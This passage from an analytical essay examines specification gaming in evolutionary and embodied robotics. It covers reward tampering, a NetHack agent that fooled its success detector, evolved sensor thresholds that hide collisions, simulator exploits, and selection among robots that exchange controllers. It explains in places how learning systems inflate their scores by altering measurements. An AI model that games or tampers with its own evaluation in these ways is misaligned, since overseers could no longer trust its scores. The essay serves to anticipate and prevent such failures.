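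The rear bumper lowers the score for fast reverse driving to 2 if it detects all four bumps. If it detected only two, reversing would score 6 and still beat careful driving.

Even with a perfect rear bumper, circling on open floor outscores careful driving. Circling now has the highest score, 9, although it cleans the same ring of floor over and over. This loophole was hidden before because controllers that drove in reverse scored slightly higher.

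The designer could also penalise turning. Braccini's formula divides the points for each step by 1 plus the average turn so far, in degrees per step, so a robot that turns by one degree at every step keeps only half its points. But a cleaning robot in a furnished room has to turn often, so this would also penalise good controllers. Rewarding newly covered floor fits the task better, but the robot would need a map. If it builds the map by counting wheel rotations, wheel slip can cause it to record floor it has already covered as new.

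The robot could already earn points under the original formula by slipping its wheels. Suppose it pushes against a wall on a polished floor, staying in place while its wheels turn the equivalent of ten metres. If the counter records the long press as a single bump, the score is 10 − 2 = 8, which is more than careful driving earns.

### Blind spots and altered measurements

When the cleaner drives backwards, it hits things where it has no sensor, but its bumper, counter and formula all work as designed. A controller might instead alter the measuring process, so that the same event produces a different number. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. They point out that any task specification exists physically somewhere, for example as a function stored on a computer, and that a system acting in the real world may be able to change it.

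A controller can alter the measurement through software only if it can write to something that affects the score, such as the stored scores, a sensor's threshold, a calibration constant, the clock or the scoring code. GenProg's candidates had such access and deleted the files of correct answers. Thompson's circuit could have raised its score without distinguishing the tones if it had been able to change the calibration constants used in that score. A cleaner's network that only outputs two wheel speeds has no such access, provided the rest of the software uses those outputs only to set the wheel speeds.

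The network can still affect the sensors physically, because the wheels move the body that carries them. Suppose the cleaner drives under a low radiator and its front bumper jams in the pressed position. The counter records one bump and then no more. In later trials, driving forward fast scores 10 and driving carefully scores 7, so selection now favours the controller that hits more furniture.

The jam also affects the search differently from a blind spot, because a jammed front bumper removes the penalty for every later controller, even those that had no part in jamming it. A missing rear bumper helps only controllers that reverse, so selection spreads them. Removing the controller that caused the jam would not restore the penalty, because somebody would still have to free the bumper.

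Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that altered what a detector registered, although it had no access to the scoring code. The agent, a reinforcement learning program, had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The scoring program checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player. The agent stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. This made the player hallucinate, which kept changing how nearby monsters appeared. When one of them took on the Oracle's symbol, the scoring program registered a success. It recorded success in 40% of the agent's attempts. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that their algorithm found it because it explored the game more deeply. A small controller with a few thousand trials would be less likely to find such a long chain of steps,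 but it may need only one collision to jam a bumper.

Evolution can also exploit a measurement that comes from a learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber, whose 2018 experiment appears in the same catalogue, trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom and then evolved a small controller inside the imitation. The controller came to move in a way that stopped the imitated monsters from firing and put out fireballs that had begun to form. It would have failed in the real game. The researchers noted that the controller had access to the model's internal state, which made the model easier to manipulate. A robot might use a similar model to practise without wearing out its motors, but its score would depend on the model as well as on its sensors.

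### Evolving how a robot reads its sensors

In most evolved robots, the sensors and the software that reads them stay fixed while the controller changes. Braccini proposes evolving the interpretation of the sensors instead. A "metasensor" is a layer that processes sensor signals and passes the result to an existing controller. This would let an engineer give a robot a new task without changing its control software, and Braccini hopes it could also compensate for errors and physical damage during the robot's lifetime.

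Braccini tested the idea on a simulated robot that steered away from light. The new task was to avoid three red areas that covered about a third of the floor. The metasensor had four sensors facing the ground and a small neural network, which produced light signals for the robot's two light sensors. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 evolved the network's weights for 100 generations. Over 30 runs, the robot spent a median of 53.5 out of 1,000 steps on red areas with the best networks, compared with an average of 77.9 with handwritten rules.

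The evolved network could not tamper with its own score in this experiment. It could change what the robot's light sensors received, but the score used the ground sensors directly. If the score had used signals that had already passed through the evolved layer, a network could have earned points by converting the signal for red floor into the signal for safe floor.

The cleaning robot shows how easily selection could reach such a loophole. Suppose its evolved layer includes the force needed for a contact to count as a bump. In a trial of fast forward driving, the robot hits four objects with forces of 2, 4, 6 and 8 newtons:

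| Force needed to record a bump | Recorded bumps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 newton | 4 | 2 |
| 3 newtons | 3 | 4 |
| 5 newtons | 2 | 6 |
| 7 newtons | 1 | 8 |
| 9 newtons | 0 | 10 |

Each increase in the threshold raises the score, even though the robot still hits all four objects just as hard. Evolution can therefore reach the highest score in small steps. With the threshold at 5 newtons, fast driving already scores more than the 5 points that careful driving earned in the earlier table.

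Evolving the position of the sensors could have a similar effect. Braccini describes an earlier study in which a genetic algorithm could change both the controller and the positions and ranges of its sensors. The evolved robots used fewer sensors than were available, even though the score did not penalise extra ones. Using fewer is an advantage if the sensors only help steer the robot, but if they also record collisions for the score, losing one creates a blind spot like the Roomba's, and selection would favour the loss.

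This route is mostly hypothetical for now. Braccini cites Gordon Pask's attempts to evolve physical sensors in 1958 and Thompson's work on evolved circuits, and says that researchers have done little in this direction since. Evolved sensing is attractive in the field because it can adjust to worn sensors, but the same adjustments can inflate the score. If an old bumper switch starts closing whenever the robot brakes, a higher threshold is a genuine repair, and it raises the score just as ignoring real collisions would. A designer can prevent tampering by calculating the score from the raw switch signal, but then false bumps from braking still count, and selection will favour controllers that avoid braking.

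## What trials in a real environment change

A robot in the field works under conditions that most of the catalogued experiments lacked. Its physics has no bugs, no two trials start alike, its motors wear out and the seasons change. Some of these conditions remove certain loopholes and some create new ones, contrary to the second half of premise 4, which says that none of them removes the loopholes.

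### Exploits that exist only in simulation

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested how well controllers evolved in a simulator worked on the real robot. A few years earlier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones.

The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. Jakobi and colleagues measured how its sensors and motors behaved and fitted the simulator's equations to the results. They set the simulator's random noise to three levels: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. At each level they ran evolution five times on each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving to a lamp. They loaded the evolved controllers onto the real Khepera and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched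 the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, driving to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average comes from only five runs, but both tasks show the same pattern.

Evolution could exploit too little noise or too much. In the simulator without noise, one robot always turned exactly ninety degrees. This kept it going round the room indefinitely and scored well, although its network was blind on one side. The real Khepera never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it strayed from the circuit and hit things on its blind side. In the simulator with doubled noise, one robot steered by two light sensors that were both only just lit when it faced the lamp. Occasionally, the noise raised both readings at once and drove the robot forward. This rarely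 happened on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

Neither controller would have done well on a device that learns by driving, because both would have scored poorly in real trials. The same is true of Cheney's vibrating robots.

However, neither a more accurate simulator nor trials in a real arena will correct a flaw in the scoring formula if the same formula is used throughout. In the obstacle task, the robot was meant to cover as much ground as possible without crashing, but the formula rewarded speed and straightness and had no term for ground covered. With realistic noise, three of the five runs produced robots that followed the walls. Their behaviour carried over well to the real Khepera, scoring 7, 9 and 7 for how closely it matched the simulation, but only 4, 6 and 7 for quality. A robot that keeps to the walls presumably leaves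 the middle of the arena unvisited.

Real trials also take much longer than simulated ones. Each run had 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials, or about 11 hours of driving. A workstation of the time could simulate an obstacle run in about 40 minutes. One compromise is to start evolution in simulation and finish it on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues mention an earlier group whose controllers did badly when first loaded onto the Khepera but became robust after a few more generations of real trials.

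### Noise and unequal starts

A simulator can start every candidate from the same spot. Bredeche and colleagues point out that this is typically not feasible for robots working on their own. Each controller has to begin where the last one stopped, which may be open floor or a tight corner.

Nordin and Banzhaf (1996), in *An On-Line Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot*, used genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, to control a real Khepera robot. They accepted unequal starts, so each program drove the robot briefly from whatever situation the robot was in. The better programs in a small group became parents. A single comparison could be unfair, but successful programs and their descendants had to cope with many situations. The robot quickly learned to avoid obstacles and follow objects, and the programs generalised well.

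The score for avoiding obstacles subtracted the proximity sensor readings and added a reward for driving fast and straight. Without that reward, a robot could have scored well by standing still or spinning in an open space. Unequal starting conditions would not have prevented this, since standing still scores well wherever there is room.

In *Dynamical Properties of the Fitness Landscape of a GP Controlled Random Morphology*, Dittrich, Skusa and colleagues measured how much a robot's starting point matters. The robot was an arbitrary arrangement of servo motors joined by brass rods. It crawled over a carpet, dragging its cable and a computer mouse that recorded its movement. They alternated two fixed controllers so that changes in the scores came mainly from the robot's position and surroundings.

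The scores fell as the cable stretched and the robot turned to a direction where the carpet gripped harder. They jumped whenever somebody carried the robot back to its starting point. Two controllers with similar average quality kept swapping ranks, because one did better on curves and the other on straight stretches. In the hardest positions, the scores no longer distinguished a good controller from a mediocre one.

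This variation works against exploits that depend on precise conditions. Jakobi and colleagues found that evolution without noise favoured "hit or miss" strategies, which scored extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With realistic noise, these strategies missed more often and were less likely to survive. An exploit that works from almost any starting position, such as driving backwards on a robot with no rear bumper, can survive this variation.

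### Repeat trials

The usual remedy for noise is to test each controller several times and average the scores. If luck gives a single trial an error with standard deviation σ, the average of *k* independent trials has an error of

σ / √*k*.

Averaging nine trials cuts the random error in a controller's score to a third, but takes nine times as much testing. Averaging does not reduce the gain from a persistent loophole, which adds the same amount to the score in every trial.

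Repeating trials can even make the designer more likely to select a controller that exploits a loophole. In the earlier example of the robot cleaner, careful driving scored 5 and fast reverse driving, whose bumps went unrecorded, scored 10. Suppose each trial's score also includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 3. After one trial each, careful driving scores higher about 12% of the time. After nine trials each, it has the higher average score in only about one in 5,000 comparisons.

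Repeat trials reduce gaming indirectly, because they leave time for fewer candidates. At 16 trials per candidate, the robot that practises for two hours a day tests about 2,700 controllers a year instead of 43,800. Its chance of finding a one-in-10,000 loophole falls from 99% to 24%, but it also becomes less likely to find a good controller.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. On Dittrich's carpet, the difficult stretches lasted for many trials in a row, so nine consecutive trials might all fall within one. Spreading the repeats over several days would make this less likely.

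Re-testing only the current best controller is cheaper. Montanier and Bredeche (2009), in *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics*, describe and extend an algorithm that does this on a single robot, with only two controllers in memory, a champion and a challenger. The cycle works as follows:

1. Most of the time, the algorithm makes a challenger by adding random changes to the champion. A challenger that scores higher takes the champion's place. If it fails, the next random changes are twice as large, which widens the search.
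2. At random intervals, the algorithm tests the champion again, and the new score overwrites the old one.
3. Before each trial, the new controller drives for a short recovery period that doesn't count, so that it can get out of a bad starting position. On a real four-wheeled robot, this lasted seven seconds.

Overwriting penalizes a good champion for one unlucky re-test, but it removes lucky champions quickly. In one run, a controller became champion at evaluation 126 with a lucky score, and a re-test at evaluation 132 showed that the score was luck. In another run, a good controller became champion at evaluation 180 and survived 64 re-tests before a challenger replaced it at evaluation 538.

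Montanier and Bredeche saw the long reign as a problem because the search had stalled. In their version, a champion that survives seven re-tests goes into a "hall of fame", and the search restarts from a random controller. They treat survival as evidence that a controller is robust, which is reasonable if the score is sound. But a controller that exploited a stable loophole in the score would also pass all seven re-tests, and the device would store it in the hall of fame as one of its most reliable solutions.

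Starting each trial where the last one ended also opens a loophole. A champion that tends to finish its trials wedged in a tight corner can keep its place without driving any better, because the next challenger starts in that corner and scores badly. This works only if the champion can get out of the corner itself, since its own re-test may begin there. This is a prediction from how the algorithm works, not a reported case. The recovery period guards against it, provided that seven seconds are enough to escape.

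### Wear and damage

A real robot can break, whereas Sims's simulated creatures could fall over any number of times without harm. The Khepera's developers wanted a small, robust machine partly because controllers that learn by trial and error could badly damage a larger one. Some early experiments ran a real Khepera continuously for up to ten days.

A small risk per trial adds up over many trials. If one trial in 10,000 breaks the robot, a robot that runs 43,800 trials a year has about a 1% chance of surviving the year. To raise that chance to 90%, the designer must reduce the risk to about one trial in 400,000. The designer might therefore limit the motors' speed and current, forbid certain postures, or start from a working controller and allow only small changes to it.

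These limits remove exploits that need violent movement, and they keep the search away from strange behaviour in general. They are less effective against gentle exploits. If the weeding robot cuts the power whenever its blade motor draws a dangerous current, a controller can still press the blade into the soil just lightly enough to stay below that current and earn a high score for the whole trial.

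The limits may also rule out good controllers. In the earlier example, good controllers were a hundred times as common as exploits, and about 1% of completed searches ended in gaming. A speed limit that excluded nine tenths of the good controllers but none of the exploits would raise that share to about 9%, while one that excluded nine tenths of the exploits but none of the good controllers would lower it to about 0.1%. A designer who wants to prevent gaming as well as damage therefore has to consider which behaviours a limit leaves available.

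Damage doesn't reliably eliminate the exploits that cause it. A tall robot that gained speed by toppling over would get its high score at the end of the first trial. If its gearbox failed only after fifty falls, its controller could already have left offspring.

### Conditions that change

An exploit that depends on one room or one season stops scoring well when the conditions change, as the evolved radio would have in an open field. But a device that keeps its old controllers may reuse the exploit when the same conditions return the next year.

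Changes in the environment can also open loopholes. Suppose the manufacturer tests the weeding robot on loose sand, where a blade held in the soil meets little resistance and the motor draws little current, so holding the blade down scores almost nothing. In a customer's field of wet clay, the same behaviour gets a high score.

Testing in more places helps, but it can still miss a rare loophole. If a loophole is open in 2% of settings, a test in ten randomly chosen settings has an 82% chance of missing it. Among 10,000 devices, about 200 would operate in a setting where it is open.

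Dittrich and colleagues propose a way to separate changes in the surroundings from changes in the controller. The device regularly runs a known reference controller and divides each candidate's score by the reference score. If two or more reference controllers become hard to tell apart, the device suspends evolution until it has moved somewhere easier.

This corrects for difficulties that affect all controllers equally, but a fault in the score usually favours some controllers over others. When the robot cleaner's front bumper jammed, the score for careful driving rose from 5 points to 7, and the score for fast forward driving rose from 2 to 10. With careful driving as the reference, the relative score of fast driving would rise from 0.4 to 1.4, and the device would then rate fast driving as the better method.

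The second half of premise 4 therefore holds for exploits that are gentle, tolerate noise and work in many places, such as reversing the cleaner and pressing a blade into clay. Field trials would eliminate the many exploits in the catalogues that don't fit this description, such as those that depend on errors in simulated physics.

### Robots that carry a simulator

Some robots rarely or never score their candidates in the field. O'Dowd, Winfield and Studley's *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an Embodied Simulator and Controller for Swarm Robot* describes testing on the real robot as slow but grounded, while testing in simulation is fast but can run into the reality gap. A robot with a fast enough processor can simulate its surroundings and evolve controllers inside the simulation, where they can again exploit flaws in the simulator.

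A memory of past trials can greatly speed up learning. In *Real Time Control of a Khepera Robot using Genetic Programming*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1997) found that learning on the live robot could go no faster than the surroundings responded. When the system learned from stored experiences instead, the algorithm ran more than 2,000 times as fast, and the robot learned to avoid obstacles in 1.5 minutes, about a fortieth of the earlier time. But the memory has no record of actions the robot has never tried. If the system has to score those too, it must rely on estimates, and selection will favour actions whose estimates are too high.

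The model's speed matters as much as its errors. If the robot that practises for two hours a day sped up by the same factor of 2,000, it would test about 88 million candidates a year instead of 43,800. A one-in-a-million loophole would be almost certain to turn up, and a one-in-100-million loophole would have a 58% chance. Slow trials would no longer protect the robot from rare exploits, and it would encounter errors in its model as well as loopholes in its score.

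One approach is to evolve the simulator along with the controller. O'Dowd, Studley and Winfield (2014), in *The distributed co-evolution of an on-board simulator and controller for swarm robot*, gave a group of robots on-board simulators with differing models of the surroundings. The models competed across the group rather than being corrected by explicit measurements of the surroundings. The idea was that a better model should produce controllers that do better in reality.

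The models adapted to the real surroundings, but the result depended on whether the robots' real performance was informative about those surroundings. For example, if a simulator puts a wall in the wrong place but no controller ever drives near that wall, the mistake doesn't affect performance and can persist.

Loopholes in the real score can also hide errors in the simulator. Suppose a robot measures distance by counting wheel turns, and its simulator wrongly treats pushing against a wall as fast driving. Controllers evolved in that simulator will push against walls. On a slippery floor, their wheels will spin and the counter will record high scores, so the simulator will appear accurate. Comparing simulated scores with real ones catches only the errors that lower the measured score.

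*Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019) describes a swarm of robots with considerable computing power that evolved good controllers onboard and began to run them in less than 15 minutes. A robot could complete only fifteen one-minute trials in that time, so a search of any size has to do most of its scoring in simulation. The controllers were behaviour trees, which arrange simple conditions and actions in a branching structure that people can read. The researchers worked out how one of them functioned and then improved it considerably by hand. A person who read a controller this way could also find an exploit in it.

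Cully and his colleagues used simulation more cautiously in 2015. Their six-legged robot, the one with the elbow-walking gait, stored a map of the gaits that simulated evolution had found, with a predicted speed for each. After damage, it tried a promising gait, measured its real speed and revised its predictions for similar gaits before choosing the next. In under two minutes, it found a way to walk despite the damage. Bredeche and colleagues cite this line of work as an example of quick recovery from hardware damage.

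Unlike a robot that evolves controllers in an on-board simulator, this robot tried each gait in the real world before adopting it. If a gait was predicted to be fast only because of a bug in the simulator, it did poorly in its real trial, and the robot lowered its predictions for similar gaits. The robot could also run very few trials in two minutes, so it had little opportunity to discover new exploits on its own. It could still have adopted a gait that made it overestimate its own speed, because the real trial would have confirmed the high score.

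## Selection by survival, copying and users

Premise 5, that selection acts on the specified score, is largely true of one isolated device. Lehman and colleagues compare selection by score to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals mate. In natural selection, traits become more common when the organisms that have them leave more offspring, for whatever reason, with no breeder or target involved.

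Both kinds of selection act on devices that pass controllers to one another. A robot may score very well, but its controller never spreads if the robot stays in a corner that no other robot visits. Bredeche and colleagues point out that a robot's behaviour affects how many others it meets, so evolution can improve how robots find partners as well as how they do their task. Finding partners can conflict with the task, for example when the task is dangerous or uses energy the robot needs to keep moving.

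### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that covers both kinds of selection. In its simple form, it gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*.

- *z* is any trait that varies between controllers, such as the number of items a robot gathers in a trial.
- *w* is copying success, the number of copies a controller leaves in the next generation.
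- cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of the two, which is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive if controllers with a high *z* tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Dividing by the average *w* means that only relative success counts. If every controller left twice as many copies, the average trait would change by the same amount.

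The score affects the next generation only through its influence on *w*, because it does not appear in the equation itself. Anything else that influences *w* affects the next generation in the same way.

Suppose half the robots in a group run controller A and half run controller B. In each trial, A gathers 10 items and meets 2 other robots, while B gathers 4 items and meets 6. Each robot sends its controller to every robot it meets, and the receivers select controllers in proportion to the items they gathered. A's copying success is 10 × 2 = 20, and B's is 4 × 6 = 24.

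The average *w* is 22, the average *z* is 7, and the average of *w* × *z* is (200 + 96) / 2 = 148. The covariance is 148 − 22 × 7 = −6, so the average number of items falls by 6/22, or about 0.27. The worse worker spreads even though the receivers prefer good workers. If nothing else changes, after ten generations B makes up 86% of the group and the average has fallen from 7 items to 4.8.

Other rules for copying give different results with the same two controllers:

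| What determines copying | A's success | B's success | Change in average items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items only, as on an isolated device | 10 | 4 | +1.29 |
| Items × meetings | 20 | 24 | −0.27 |
| Meetings only | 2 | 6 | −1.50 |

A would do better than B if the receivers chose more strictly. For example, if they weighted controllers by the square of the number of items gathered, A's success would be 200 and B's would be 96.

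Controller B gathers 4 items and the device correctly records 4, so it is not gaming its score. An owner would therefore see the group's average score fall, whereas specification gaming makes the score rise.

Copying by contact can work against gaming. If holding the blade in the soil anchors the weeding robot to one spot, the robot meets few others, so its high score does little to spread its controller. But a cleaner that drives in reverse gets about as far as one that drives forwards, so its controller has about as many chances to spread.

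### Robots without a score

The last row of the table describes a real algorithm, which Bredeche and Montanier (2010) called mEDEA. In *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, they simulated 100 small robots that had no task and no score. Each robot continually broadcast its genome over a short distance and stored the genomes it received. After 400 time steps, it deleted its own genome, picked one of the stored ones at random, mutated it and started again. A robot that had received no genomes stood still until another robot came past.

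For the first 75 generations, the robots needed only contact with one another to survive. For the next 75, they also needed energy. Each robot used one unit per step and gained 100 from each item of food, so it had to find four items per generation to break even. Food also grew back more slowly when more than half of the robots were active.

Over 100 runs, the number of active robots and the number of genomes each one received typically rose, dropped at the switch and then quickly recovered. The robots began to travel long distances, which kept them out of exhausted areas, and under some conditions they drove towards food. In three runs the population died out after the switch, even though the simulation refilled robots that had run out of energy.

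Bredeche and Montanier had no score to compare, so they tested progress by making genomes compete. They took one random genome from each of ten generations, copied each into ten robots, turned mutation off and let the robots exchange genomes for 100 generations. In more than 1,000 contests, genomes from later generations generally took over more of the robots.

The robots learned to gather food without any reward for it, but only as much as they needed, which would not have satisfied an owner who wanted the food collected. Their average energy balance stayed around zero, and Bredeche and Montanier suggest that gathering more would have left them less time to meet other robots.

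In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues ran the same algorithm on real robots. They put up to 20 e-pucks, each about 7 cm across, in an arena of 280 by 230 cm. A tracking system gave each robot the direction and distance of an object called the sun. The sun supplied no energy, and the robots got no reward for approaching it.

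In eight runs of 30 to 45 minutes, the populations often came to head for the sun anyway. When an experimenter moved it to the other end of the arena, the group following it lost a few robots and then gathered at the new place. Populations of sun-followers also had the highest number of active robots, between 15 and 19 at a time. This is probably because robots heading for the same landmark meet one another there, so any conspicuous object would have worked.

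The behaviour was not stable. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the first group of sun-followers broke up after about 400 seconds, and the number of active robots fell to eight before a larger group formed. The researchers attribute such changes to the small population. Still, the behaviour spread on physical robots because it helped controllers get copied. Robots sent to inspect a field might collect around a gatepost in the same way if selection did not reward inspection.

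### Adding a task

*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) added a task to mEDEA. In an arena with 150 green and 150 red pucks, 100 simulated robots collected pucks by driving over them. After about 2,000 time steps, a robot stopped and became an "egg" for 200 steps, during which passing robots sent it their genomes and puck counts. The egg then ranked these genomes by puck count, selected one with a preference for higher counts, and restarted with a mutated copy of it. In a control experiment, eggs selected genomes at random.

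Over 64 repetitions of each experiment, the robots collected far more pucks when eggs took the counts into account, and their genomes still reached eggs as often as in the control, about 40 times per 1,000 steps. Selection first favoured robots that travelled far, and the number of pucks mattered more later.

This is encouraging for a designer, but the task was easy to combine with copying, because a robot that drives around a lot finds more pucks and also passes more eggs. In terms of the Price equation, the number of items collected rose with the number of meetings, unlike in the example of A and B.

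In another version, robots that collected both colours moved more slowly, down to half speed for an equal mix. Most populations then collected almost entirely one colour, though both counted equally towards the score. The researchers countered this with an exchange rate, which made a puck worth more when its colour was scarce among the genomes an egg had received. This kept populations collecting both colours when the penalty for mixing was moderate, but failed when it was very high.

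The strength of selection also depended on seemingly technical details such as the robots' communication range and lifetime. With a range of about a third of a robot's length, selection built up more slowly and stayed weaker than with a range of one length. Halving the robots' lifetime seemed to strengthen selection for collecting pucks by orders of magnitude. However, Haasdijk and colleagues measured this by the probability that the link between pucks and offspring arose by chance. That probability also falls when more robots enter the calculation, and shorter lives mean more robots in each interval, so the larger count may explain part of the increase.

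### When the task shortens a robot's life

If survival always outweighed the score, robots would avoid any task that harmed them. Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested this by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck a robot collected cut its remaining lifetime by 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50%, depending on the experiment. At 50%, a robot that collected three pucks in quick succession would keep only an eighth of its remaining time, and so would have far fewer chances to pass on its genome.

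The robots learned to avoid the poisonous pucks when eggs chose at random. They kept collecting them when eggs chose by puck count, and with penalties of up to 20% their collection rate per step of active life was almost the same as when the pucks were harmless. At 50% the rate dropped, but they still collected many more pucks than robots without the task. These results are medians of 32 runs at each setting.

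Haasdijk was surprised by this and compared the strength of the two pressures by measuring the correlation between what a robot did and how many offspring it had. With no task, the correlation between distance travelled and offspring was about 0.1. With the task, the correlation between pucks and offspring was clearly higher for penalties up to 20%, and slightly higher even at 50%. He concluded that a small difference in strength can decide which pressure prevails.

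This is good evidence for premise 5 even among robots that exchange controllers, at least when the receivers choose strictly by score. It is less encouraging for the owner, because if the lost lifetime represented gearbox wear, these robots would ruin their gearboxes to collect more pucks, despite the pressure to survive.

A designer could instead leave selection entirely to the environment and extend a robot's lifetime when it does the task. *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance* (Haasdijk, 2016) describes robots that chose partners at random but gained extra lifetime for every puck they picked up. The robots learned to pick up pucks, but in every setting Haasdijk considered, a larger bonus led to worse performance at the task.

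Part of the reason was that longer lives left robots with fewer opportunities to spread their genomes. The egg phase of the 2014 experiment shows how this could happen. A robot that lives for 2,000 steps and then waits as an egg for 200 can receive genomes 9% of the time. If its life doubles to 4,000 steps, this falls to 5%, so other robots meet fewer eggs. Haasdijk also found that larger bonuses weakened selection even when robots could spread their genomes. He concluded that large bonuses put too much weight on one aspect of behaviour and kept evolution from exploring others.

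The energy supply has a similar effect. In *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm*, Steyven, Hart and Paechter (2016) used a variant of mEDEA and varied the amount of energy available and the energy value of each source. They found that the environment must make survival possible while still putting enough pressure on the robots for new behaviour to emerge. A researcher can search for this balance in a simulation, but on a farm the weather and the charging points determine much of it.

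In *The Cost of Communication* (Steyven, Hart and Paechter, 2015), broadcasting a genome used up energy, as it does on a real battery-powered device, and this selected for robots that kept their energy levels high. The paper also tested having robots vary their broadcasting according to their fitness, an obvious way to give good controllers an advantage, and found that this made the robots less likely to survive.

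### Parasites and false signals

In the catalogue of 32 anecdotes, the clearest case of selection without a score is Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990. In Tierra, short programs copied themselves inside a simulated computer. Ray deliberately made the copying unreliable, and the system removed the programs that were oldest or made the most errors. He expected to spend years adjusting it, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

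Some programs in this ecology were parasites, which had lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. They were shorter without that code, so each copy took less processing time. Other programs then evolved immunity, and "hyper-parasites" took the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves.

Parasites like these can arise only if one program can execute part of another. In mEDEA and in the puck experiments, a fixed program does all the copying and the evolved network only drives the wheels, so a network cannot use another's copying code. Designers would lose this protection if they let robots evolve the communication software too.

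Sara Mitri and her colleagues scored their robots on finding food and avoiding poison, both marked by large red lights that looked different only from close by. Each robot also had a blue light. Under conditions meant to favour cooperation, robots evolved to light up at the food, which showed others where it was. But in some cases, once robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to shine blue at the poison. In other experiments, robots still lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see them.

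A robot can benefit from misleading its rivals because selection compares their scores. It can gain on them by finding more food or by making them find less, but only the first helps the owner. According to Bredeche and colleagues, every study in their review that gave robots a task scored each robot's performance independently of the others'. They note that such a score is unlikely to capture what a robot contributes to the group. For example, heading for the largest patch of food may be a reasonable choice for each robot, but if they all do it, the group may collect less than it could.

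On an isolated device, candidates run one after another and cannot signal to each other. They can still affect each other's scores by leaving the robot in a good or bad starting position.

### Junk code and falling mutation rates

Two other cases in the catalogue can arise on a single device. Both involve changes in traits between parent and copy. The simple Price equation leaves these changes out, and the full equation has a second term for their average. Mutation usually makes the average change harmful, so a controller gains an advantage if mutation damages its offspring less.

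Early experiments in genetic programming produced an example of this called "bloat". The evolved programs grew larger with each generation until testing them made the search extremely slow. Researchers could delete much of the code without changing what the programs did. This useless code spread because mutations to it did no harm. Suppose each offspring receives one random change. In a program of 20 working instructions, that change always hits working code. If the program also has 180 useless instructions, the change hits working code only 10% of the time, and the other 90% of offspring work as well as their parent.

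In this example, the junk helps because the number of changes is fixed. If each instruction had its own fixed chance of changing, extra instructions would not protect the working ones from mutation, though they could still absorb some of the damage from crossover. A neural network of fixed shape cannot bloat, but NEAT networks can grow, so they need a size limit, especially on a small chip.

In the other case, researchers let a population evolve its own mutation rate and expected better results, but evolution turned mutation off. Suppose 30% of mutated offspring are worse than their parent and die out, while the rest do equally well. A lineage that never mutates grows 1.43 times as fast as one that always does, and after ten generations it has a 35-fold advantage. Rare improvements might help later, but by then few mutating controllers are left.

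A device that had stopped mutating would be hard to recognise. Its controllers would still do their task and get good scores, and the steady scores would suggest that the search had found the best solution. The fault would show only when conditions changed and the device failed to adapt.

Setting a minimum mutation size is a simple way to stop populations from switching mutation off. Bredeche and Montanier also let each genome carry its own mutation size, but they kept it between 0.01 and 0.5. Most of their populations recovered when they suddenly needed food. According to Lehman and colleagues, the problem also disappears when selection is not restricted to short-term improvement.

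| Case | What spread | Can it arise on one isolated device? |
|---|---|---|
| Robots gathering at the "sun" | Meeting other robots | No |
| Parasites in Tierra | Using a neighbour's copying code | Only if the device runs many self-copying programs together |
| False light signals | Lowering competitors' scores | No, but one trial can leave the next with a bad start |
| Bloat | Offspring that survive mutation | Yes, if controllers can grow |
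| Falling mutation rates | Offspring identical to the parent | Yes, if the rate itself evolves |

Premise 5 therefore holds for an isolated device with a controller size limit and a fixed mutation rate. For a group that exchanges controllers, it holds only to the extent that the score outweighs everything else that affects copying.

### Users who switch off, reset or return a device

Owners may also influence which controllers survive. A farmer who sees weeds left standing can reset the robot, and a dissatisfied customer can return a cleaner. If the device is isolated, this removes one controller without spreading any other. Selection by users requires that the surviving controllers be copied to other devices. This would happen if devices exchanged controllers directly, since a robot put away in a cupboard cannot send its controller to others, or if the manufacturer loaded new products with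 controllers from devices that customers had kept.

Selection by people can drive evolution. On the website Picbreeder, users evolve pictures by choosing which ones to breed. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding from a picture of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car. But unlike a Picbreeder user, who sees the whole of each picture before choosing, a robot's owner sees only a small part of what the robot does.

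There is a good case that selection by users would correct specification gaming, because the owner's judgement does not depend on the device's sensors or scoring formula. A farmer can see that a weeding robot has left the weeds, however high its score. If farmers reset robots that leave weeds and the others pass on their controllers, the covariance between leaving weeds and being copied becomes negative, and the exploit declines even though its score is still high.

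The argument against this is that owners act only on what they notice. A cleaner that skips the floor under the bed finishes sooner, and its owner may well prefer it to a thorough one. An owner also has fewer reasons to reset a cleaner that spends most of its time out of sight. Human judges similarly approved of the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

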